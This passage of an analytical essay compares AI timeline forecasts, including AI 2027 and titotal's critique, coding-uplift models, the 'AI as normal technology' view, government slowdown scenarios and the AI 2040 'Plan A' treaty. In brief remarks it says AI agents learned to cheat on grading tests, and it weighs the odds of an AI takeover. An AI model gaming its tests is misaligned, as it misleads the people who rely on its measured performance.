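titotal endorsed none of them. The middle of 2026 has now passed without a superhuman coder, so the first story was wrong, and so was the second as far as Jurkovic's threshold is concerned. The last story is harder to test, because titotal picked the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily and the best 80% horizon had only reached about 3 hours by April 2026.

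### The second method

AI 2027 favors a more complicated method called "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to about half a month and adds estimates for several other gaps, such as working in a large codebase without clear feedback.

The appendix showed an S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, with a ceiling of 2.0. The forecasters estimated that the best human would score 1.5. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fitted curve levelled off almost at once and never reached 1.5. This shows that the ceiling was a judgement, though the refitted curve is hardly a sensible forecast. More importantly, the simulation used dates the forecasters entered themselves, not the fitted curve. Jurkovic's 80 percent interval ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in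 January 2031, while the S-curve's ended in early 2027. titotal first accused the forecasters of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought readers would believe that the S-curve fed into the result.

The acceleration terms mattered here too. Removing the research speed-up from Lifland's version moved the median date back by four years.

### The authors' replies

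Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented their model, and apologised. They also agreed to explain that the "exponential" case accelerates and that the RE-Bench dates had been adjusted by judgement. They thought it plausible that RE-Bench should be dropped from the method, since it was partly left over from a version written before METR published its time horizons.

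They withdrew one argument for superexponential growth. The argument, made in the appendix, was that AI companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that correcting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal showed that the correction would probably make it look less superexponential. If a company held one model back for seven months after training and the next for only one, the releases would be six months closer together than the training dates, so progress would look faster than it was.

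But they stood by their main case for a shrinking doubling time. They argued that, for people, a two-month project takes few skills beyond those needed for a one-month project, while a two-day task may be much harder than a one-day task. The case is stronger for very long tasks. Going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because anyone who can keep a project on course for a century has already solved most of the problems that length creates. An AI that was better than humans at everything might have no limit on its horizon, though they weren't sure that METR's definition allows this. They conceded that their curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible.

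titotal doubted that any of this holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Late on the curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies could hardly add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the benefit of AI doing the research is a separate term in the model. This is a good objection to the far end of the curve. It is weaker for the part that the forecast relies on, since Jurkovic's threshold is only ten doublings from the start.

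The wider disagreement was about what a model is for. titotal wanted either strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to past data before anyone based decisions on a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that nobody can yet validate a model that includes all the factors they consider important. Leaving out AI's effect on AI research because it's hard to measure would mean assuming that the effect is zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. They considered theirs the "least bad" model available. Publishing it let people see where their dates came from and gave others something to improve, and Kokotajlo himself moved to a later date largely because of the model. An updated version with medians in 2029 and 2030 still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Even without inherent superexponential growth, the chance stayed above 10 percent. So they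 thought their main conclusion, that superhuman coders might well arrive by 2027, still held.

That conclusion is much more modest than the story, and titotal's critique doesn't refute it. The critique does weaken the impression that the date came from a calculation. In the discussion, Lifland accepted that the appendix includes no prominent statement of how much depends on intuitive choices, but worried that adding one might lead some readers to dismiss the appendix entirely.

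### Which breaks were declared

Measured against the trend that METR reported in March 2025, a doubling every 7 months, the forecast contains three main departures.

The first is the starting doubling time of 4.5 months. *AI 2027* stated it and had decent evidence for it, since METR had seen faster growth in 2024. titotal objected that the forecast should have estimated the long-run trend instead of the current one. Later data favoured the 4.5-month figure. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days (4.4 months) for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

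AI 2027 also states in its text that the doubling time shrinks, but it gives no equation, so few readers can have known that the curve reaches infinity in 45 months. It gives reasons to expect some acceleration, but none for choosing 10 percent or for preferring this curve to others that accelerate, so that part of the departure was unjustified.

The research speed-up is the hardest of the three to judge, and it most needed fixing. The appendix describes it, and the mechanism is plausible. But about 40 percent of the forecast was labelled "exponential", which hid the speed-up and makes it an unstated break there. Its size also conflicted with Jurkovic's own estimate.

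### The later models

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because the authors now expected less of a research speed-up before that point. The new milestone, the Automated Coder, was slightly less demanding than a superhuman coder. It is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

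In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates closer again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, compared each of its measurable predictions for 2025 with what had happened and calculated how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. More data raised the figure to about 75 percent in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the choice of metrics and the averaging method.

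They converted this pace into a date. The scenario has coding automated at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, that would take 1.75/0.75, or 2.3 years, until mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would take until early 2028. The calculation only stretches the scenario's timeline, so it assumes that the sharp acceleration will still happen, but later. Someone who doubts the acceleration has no reason to accept the date, however accurate the scenario was for its first year and a half.

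AI 2027's predictions about technology have generally done better than those about how governments and the public would react. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power in the middle of 2026, but there is no sign that it has. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security is good enough to keep out the best criminal hackers, while the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic's and OpenAI's was not. Public concern about AI hadn't risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it. However, the scenario put China about six months behind, close to the seven months that the Epoch Capabilities Index suggested.

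### The coding-uplift model

By August 2026 the authors no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and different views about superexponential growth lead to very different dates. They added two other methods, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight.

The simple version of the uplift model has three parameters. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference to software engineers, so the model extends the part above 1. If uplift is *u*₀ today, an Automated Coder needs *u*₁, and (uplift − 1) doubles every *d* months, the wait is

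*t* = *d* × log₂[(*u*₁ − 1)/(*u*₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x today, 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The part above 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. That takes about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes about 15 months, giving November 2027.

| Uplift today | Uplift needed | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
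|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 21 months | 15 months |
| 2x | 32x | 25 months | 17 months |
| 4x | 20x | 13 months | 9 months |
| 1.04x | 20x | 44 months | 31 months |

The 32x comes from the project's full model, the 4x from an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, and the 1.04x from the bottom of the range METR measured in a study of programmers. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because METR thought people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Unlike the 2025 curve, this one changes with its starting value, so it passes the test that the nanosecond run failed. Someone who disagrees about the date can also identify which number they dispute.

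The doubling time is the weakest number. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The forecast lengthened that to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The forecast notes that employees may exaggerate, and that a steady exaggeration wouldn't create this much growth. But the two surveys didn't measure quite the same thing. The 1.25x was the median among about 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean. With only two points, nobody can tell how much of the growth came from this change of measure.

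An uplift of 20x is also a flawed endpoint. If AI did 95 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5 percent at their old speed, uplift would be exactly 20x, but the company would still need its engineers. A commenter on the August post made a similar objection. The full model addresses this by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people can. That seems likely in the long run, but it doesn't tell us whether automating the last 5 percent will take a month or three years.

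Two further assumptions are declared departures. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 10-fold a year for several years, but the forecasters used 5- to 7-fold in the revenue method because they expected growth to slow. Over two years, this gives a quarter to a half of the revenue that the trend would. They gave some reason for the lower rate but chose its size by judgement. They also stated that their dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were ambiguous because the supporting documents implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed none. Anyone who now quotes the dates without this condition will repeat the mistake of those who quoted RCP8.5 without its assumptions.

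The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model before settling on its inputs.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Less than three months later, the authors changed their minds again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

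In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, apparently by taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance at 35 to 65 percent that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

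Their own model had made this unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the fastest of the three sets, it had given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November, a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. One of their new methods keeps the old model and discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This is risky, because a result so unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong, and the surviving runs come from the part of it that has been tested least. The forecasters looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions. They also tried several simple extrapolations, which mostly pointed to dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

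nostalgebraist (2024) reads the evidence differently. A November 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had a single speed-up from the same training method, a year after OpenAI. This is a serious alternative to feedback from AI research. It predicts a faster but straight trend from here on, while feedback predicts a trend that keeps bending upwards. There are too few data since late 2025 to choose between them.

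Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later suspected that more computing power for experiments explained much of the acceleration. Tadepalli also noted that evidence about automating AI research does not bear on the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, where progress may depend on collecting data from other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 percent and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as a "baseline scenario" when it was only a possibility.

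Naam disputes that the scenario is tracking reality at all. The scenario's curve for the time horizon at 80 percent success was 111 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 114 times Google's. The curve was also about three times the estimates derived from benchmarks, so it was too high even for the kind of task it forecasts.

### How a flawed model can still track events

There are three reasons why a scenario can fail an audit of its model and still follow events fairly well.

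AI 2027 drew on war games, expert feedback and its authors' judgement as well as the model. The authors didn't simply accept the model's results. For example, it put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030. Some participants in the discussion with titotal thought the calculations were best understood as a check that the story didn't contradict reasonable assumptions. If so, errors in the calculations weaken the support for the story without making it false.

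The disputed terms also make little difference at first. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours by mid-April 2026, while the shrinking doubling time gives 2.6 hours. Models reached 3 hours that month, a little above both, so the measurement is almost no help in deciding which curve is right. AI 2027 clearly got the starting pace right, and that was enough to make it more accurate than the many forecasters who, as Todd found, expected too little progress.

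Finally, a forecast can include the right mechanism but use the wrong equation for it. If METR's estimate holds up, AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably by late 2026, as AI 2027 predicted. This supports including the effect, but not the original formula, which implied a speed-up between 2022 and 2025 that the forecasters themselves didn't believe in.

A good record in 2025 and 2026 therefore lends little support to the scenario's predictions for 2027, when the acceleration takes over. The two curves then separate quickly. By August 2027, the constant doubling time gives an 80% horizon of about 25 hours and the shrinking one gives about 340 hours, even without allowing for faster research. If METR can still measure horizons that long, its results will clearly distinguish the two curves.

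## Scenarios in which progress slows or is held back

A scenario in which AI changes little by 2030 needs the same scrutiny as *AI 2027*. The time horizon is doubling every 4 months, and OpenAI is gaining 400 million users a year. The scenario's author has to say which of these trends will stop, or explain why they can continue without the effects that other people expect.

### Fast capabilities, slow effects

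In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the trends can continue for a long time without producing those effects. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" despite the large changes they brought. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. As a summary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out, buying more chips can't speed up the later stages.

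Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Prospect gives two of their examples: AI tools for predicting sepsis often fail in real hospitals, and self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road. They also mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

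The view of AI as normal technology is consistent with baseline trends in compute and capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They were puzzled when people came round to their view after finding GPT-5 disappointing, because a single weak model or breakthrough is not evidence either way.

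Narayanan and Kapoor hold fixed the delay between a new capability and its effect on the economy. On the baseline, the 50% time horizon reaches about 4,300 hours, or two working years, by the end of 2028. If the baseline and their assumption both hold, AI systems will by then complete half of the two-year software tasks in a test like METR's, while most workplaces run much as they do today. Both can hold because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. But the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it would have to become very large, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large they expect it to get.

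Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, decline to write scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They think that social effects depend too much on human choices for anyone to predict their timing. This is a respectable position, but it leaves few numbers to check. Their most testable predictions are that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

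### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu did give a number. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work that would use AI by the average cost saving. For the share, he started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, weighted by its economic value, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within the decade. For the saving, he used early experiments in which AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent, and adjusted for labour being a little over half of total costs. The result is a productivity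 gain of less than 0.07 percent a year over the decade.

The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs describe the AI of about 2023. Using them for the whole decade holds the *level* of capability constant, which is a very large departure from the baseline. If companies could profitably use AI for all of the exposed work and saved twice as much on it, the gain would be 5.8 percent, almost nine times as large. Acemoglu was open about where the inputs came from, but the break from the trend is still easy to miss because the calculation has no curve that visibly flattens.

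According to the figures Todd used to score forecasts, people were doing 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, already more than the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu's estimate assumed after ten years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because using AI for a task doesn't mean it saves money. AI has also had little effect on GDP so far, so Acemoglu's low estimate could remain accurate for a few more years, though probably not because AI stayed as it was in 2023.

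### Which record to extrapolate

People who extrapolate AI's recent growth have a few years of data, while the record of how technologies spread goes back to the Industrial Revolution and shows mostly slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that if this longer record is the trend, anyone who expects AI to take over most office work by 2030 is departing from it and has to explain why.

Forecasting slow progress from the history of other technologies raises the same problem as choosing which period of AI's own record to extrapolate. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that it is too easy a step from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is fair, because the first years of almost any technology look gradual, even if it later turns out to be unusual.

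The S-curve offers a rough way to compare the two records. If adoption follows a logistic curve with initial growth rate *r*, the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling is

*T* = ln(81)/*r* ≈ 4.4/*r*.

If a technology's adoption follows a logistic curve and takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, its growth rate *r* is about 0.15, so its use never grows by more than about 16 percent a year. OpenAI's revenue has grown about 3-fold a year, as Kokotajlo notes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026. A logistic curve that starts at that pace goes from 10 to 90 percent in four years. Revenue is a better guide than user numbers because companies are unlikely to keep paying large bills for something they don't use.

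So a single thirty-year curve can't describe what has happened so far. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that growth will slow once the remaining customers are hospitals and courts, because the first customers are the easiest. Programmers, for example, already work on computers and can quickly test what an AI has written. They may well be right. The annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion in July by Todd's count, is only around 0.1% of world output. But if it kept tripling every year, in about five and a half years it would reach $40 trillion, which is Kokotajlo's figure for automating the whole economy. Either revenue growth will slow a great deal before then, or the historical record will no longer be a guide.

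Popper's advice to look for the conditions behind a trend is more useful than extrapolating every use of AI from one record. Factories had to install new machinery before they could benefit from electric motors, whereas anyone with a browser can use a chatbot. Other conditions that slow adoption remain, such as liability law, professional licences and the time it takes to build robots. It seems best to extrapolate recent growth for the use of AI on computers over the next two years or so, and to expect something closer to the historical pace in regulated and physical work.

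The historical record is least helpful for AI research, where the company that develops a model is also its first user and needs nobody's permission to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside those systems. This is convincing for hospitals but less so for research, given METR's evidence that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress in late 2026. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research, but that is a different argument from slow diffusion.

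Their views on safety don't depend on this dispute. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* bases only its argument about the labour market on the speed of diffusion. It argues separately that society can build up its defences against misuse.

### Slowdowns in official scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios that British departments can use to test their policies. AI progress slows in two of them, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". Progress also slows in "Plateau", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025) from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

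| Scenario | Progress slows | Stated causes | Financial trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | after 2028 | too little compute, limits of current model designs, poor data for specialised work | market correction in 2028, with no trigger given |
| Open Frontier | after 2028 | conflict disrupts the supply of chips | market correction in 2028, after customers switch to cheaper open models |
| Plateau | from about late 2025 | high-quality data runs out, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them | investors withdraw amid a trade war and disappointing products |

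All three slowdowns have a date and at least one cause, which is more than the IEA gave for its flat solar projections in 2018. But the size of each slowdown doesn't follow from its cause. Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe what AI can do in 2030 in almost identical terms, word for word in places, although poor data and a war over chips ought to hold back different things. This is probably because the Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and international cooperation, and both scenarios score 1 on capability. The causes explain the low score but don't determine what AI can do at that score. The OECD's scenarios had the same weakness.

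The date in Open Frontier is also hard to reconcile with its events. In that scenario, AI systems can automate "weeks-long cyber campaigns" in 2030. On the baseline, the time horizon reaches four working weeks in about May 2027, so a slowdown that begins after 2028 comes too late to explain why AI has got no further by 2030. Attacking a real network is messier than completing METR's tasks, and AI might take years longer to manage it. If so, the scenario depends on the difference between real attacks and METR's tasks as well as on the war.

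Even the scenarios in which progress "continues" may contain an unstated slowdown. In "Augmented Growth", for example, AI in 2030 completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. The Government Office for Science quotes METR's estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every 3 months. At that pace, task length would reach a working month in early 2027, or in spring 2028 at the earlier pace of one doubling every 7 months. "Or longer" does allow for much longer tasks, and the Government Office for Science warns that it did not simply extrapolate any one benchmark. Still, officials who take "continues" literally could prepare for far less progress than the trend implies.

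One limit in Slow Burn is that AI systems are still poor at producing novel insights in 2030. That began to look dated within three months, when OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Mathematics may be a special case because a computer can check the proofs, but the scenario would need to include that exception.

The British set also leaves out the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because none of its five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, although the report acknowledges that legal or cultural barriers, for example, could prevent this. A department that tested a policy against all five would not learn how the policy would perform if AI became very capable and employers hardly used it.

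Plateau has aged worse than the British scenarios, largely because it gives earlier dates. It handles the first stage well. Compute keeps growing until the middle of 2026, even though investors have lost interest, because companies had already paid for the data centres. Gordon's questions about timing draw attention to this kind of lag. The largest models pass 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, in line with the trend, but capabilities have flattened by the end of the year.

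In reality, the time horizon kept growing and the money did not run out. AI systems did learn to cheat on tests, but they kept improving. Plateau was right that coding agents would be routine by mid-2026. Readers can tell which assumptions failed because the Centre for Future Generations listed them at the top of the scenario.

The story also splits in 2027, when a fictional company bets everything on a training run five times as large as any before it. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, and share prices collapse. In the other, the run succeeds, rivals copy the model, and hackers get hold of an open version. The long plateau therefore depends on the result of one experiment as well as on the four printed assumptions.

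### Holding superintelligence back until 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In this scenario, the governments of the United States and China choose to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Lead author Thomas Larsen told Axios that he wanted the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

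In the plot that Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?*, an American president proposes a deal in 2029, and China accepts. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other inspect its data centres. New training stops while they install equipment to verify the deal, then resumes in 2030 under four principles: take as long as safety requires, publish almost all AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. To make it reversible, China builds new data centres in Canada and the United States builds them in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the deal collapsed. AI matches the best human experts in 2035, and both countries hold it at that level until they trust the methods for controlling smarter AI.

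| Departure | Does it follow from the American decision to seek a deal? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| China accepts and admits inspectors | no | China fears losing the race and also fears instability at home |
| Training stops for about six months in 2029 | yes, once China agrees | a way to check that data centres only run existing models |
| Capabilities rise under a shared ceiling and pause in 2035 | yes, while the deal lasts | regulators who can recognise dangerous systems |
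| Companies publish almost all their research | no | governments willing to force them |
| The deal lasts until 2040 | no | support from several American administrations |
| World compute reaches 60 billion H100 equivalents in 2034 | no | power, chip factories and money on a vast scale |
| The economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 | no | AI and robots spread through the economy within a few years |

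The scenario explains most carefully why China accepts the deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals must behave believably. China is behind, so a deal that guarantees a tie would be in its interest. Neither side has to trust the other, because large data centres are hard to hide and a secret project with about 1 percent of the world's chips would progress slowly.

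It's harder to explain why the deal would last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties held for decades, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If a deal had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 percent chance of surviving eleven years. At 10 percent a year, that falls to 31 percent.

The last two rows of the table are surprising for a slowdown scenario, because hardware keeps growing quickly while capabilities slow down. The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026, so reaching 60 billion in 2034 takes growth of about 2.8-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the baseline for chip sales, and it continues well past 2029, when power and money should start to limit growth. The hardware growth is deliberate, since governments can switch off or destroy a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked.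 *Additional research for Plan A* discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that the extra computing power is "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect all of it to building superintelligence if the deal broke down.

Plan A departs even further from the economic trend. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, and one that grows by 50 percent takes less than two. *Additional research for Plan A* says that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3 percent to continue, but it predicts explosive growth that would be even more extreme without regulation. In the scenario, AI systems and robots go from doing 20 percent of all work in 2032 to 85 percent in 2035. On a logistic curve, that pace means a rise from 10 to 90 percent in about four years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect fast invention and slow diffusion, while Plan A has almost the reverse.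 Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, doubts the economic argument even if the technological one is accepted, and a deal with China would not address that doubt.

The plan's starting date has become a problem too. In July, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is before the president's phone call in the scenario. By November the group thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. *Additional research for Plan A* says that things look good if the deal starts a year before the Automated Coder, but that secret projects become much more worrying if it starts later. So when the scenario begins, AI progress is already a year or two behind the group's current forecasts, though no government has slowed it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first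 and then ask China to follow, partly because negotiations might take too long.

### Why a recommendation needs a different test

Plan A would do badly as a forecast. Hamamoto reports that five of its authors gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, or 2.7 to 5.1 bits of surprisal. They gave an outright race 25 to 50 percent, or 1 to 2 bits. But Plan A is a recommendation, and the chance that it will be adopted has no bearing on whether it would work. A reader can assume the American decision, as Virmajoki would allow a historian to do, and ask what would follow.

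Everything that follows is still a forecast. Kokotajlo says that readers should treat the whole scenario as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted the main recommendations, and admits that the authors could have separated recommendation from prediction more clearly. For example, governments in the scenario pay foreigners a much smaller share of AI's profits than they pay Americans. This is a prediction about politics, and the authors would prefer a fairer split. The scenario also stipulates more than one decision, because America has to keep choosing well for eleven years, whoever is president.

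*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes in full a familiar objection from Krier, a critic of the plan, that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The authors' general defence of the format, in Hamamoto's account, is that most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed. That is a good reason to write the story, but a plan that succeeds in one story can still fail in most of the ways events might go. The war games that Kokotajlo describes are more informative. Games that began with something like Plan A went better on average, though in one of them a cruder deal limited computing power without opening up research, safety work made little progress, and a new administration abandoned the limits.

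A recommendation also has to beat the alternatives, including when people carry it out badly. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI is *a* if the deal holds and *b* if it collapses, and that some other policy offers a chance of *q*. Plan A is then the safer choice if the probability that the deal holds is greater than

(*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts *q* at 25 percent for a race and 45 percent for domestic regulation, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers. If *a* were 80 percent and *b* 15 percent, the deal would need a 15 percent chance of holding to be safer than a race and a 46 percent chance to be safer than domestic regulation. A deal with a 10 percent risk of collapse each year would be safer than a race but less safe than domestic regulation.

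Davidson's objection bears on the value of *b*. Kokotajlo thinks a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than if nobody had tried, because the two sides would destroy the new data centres and researchers would have learned something in the meantime. In that case, almost any chance of success would justify choosing the deal over a race. If the data centres survived, a late collapse of the deal could be worse than racing from the start.
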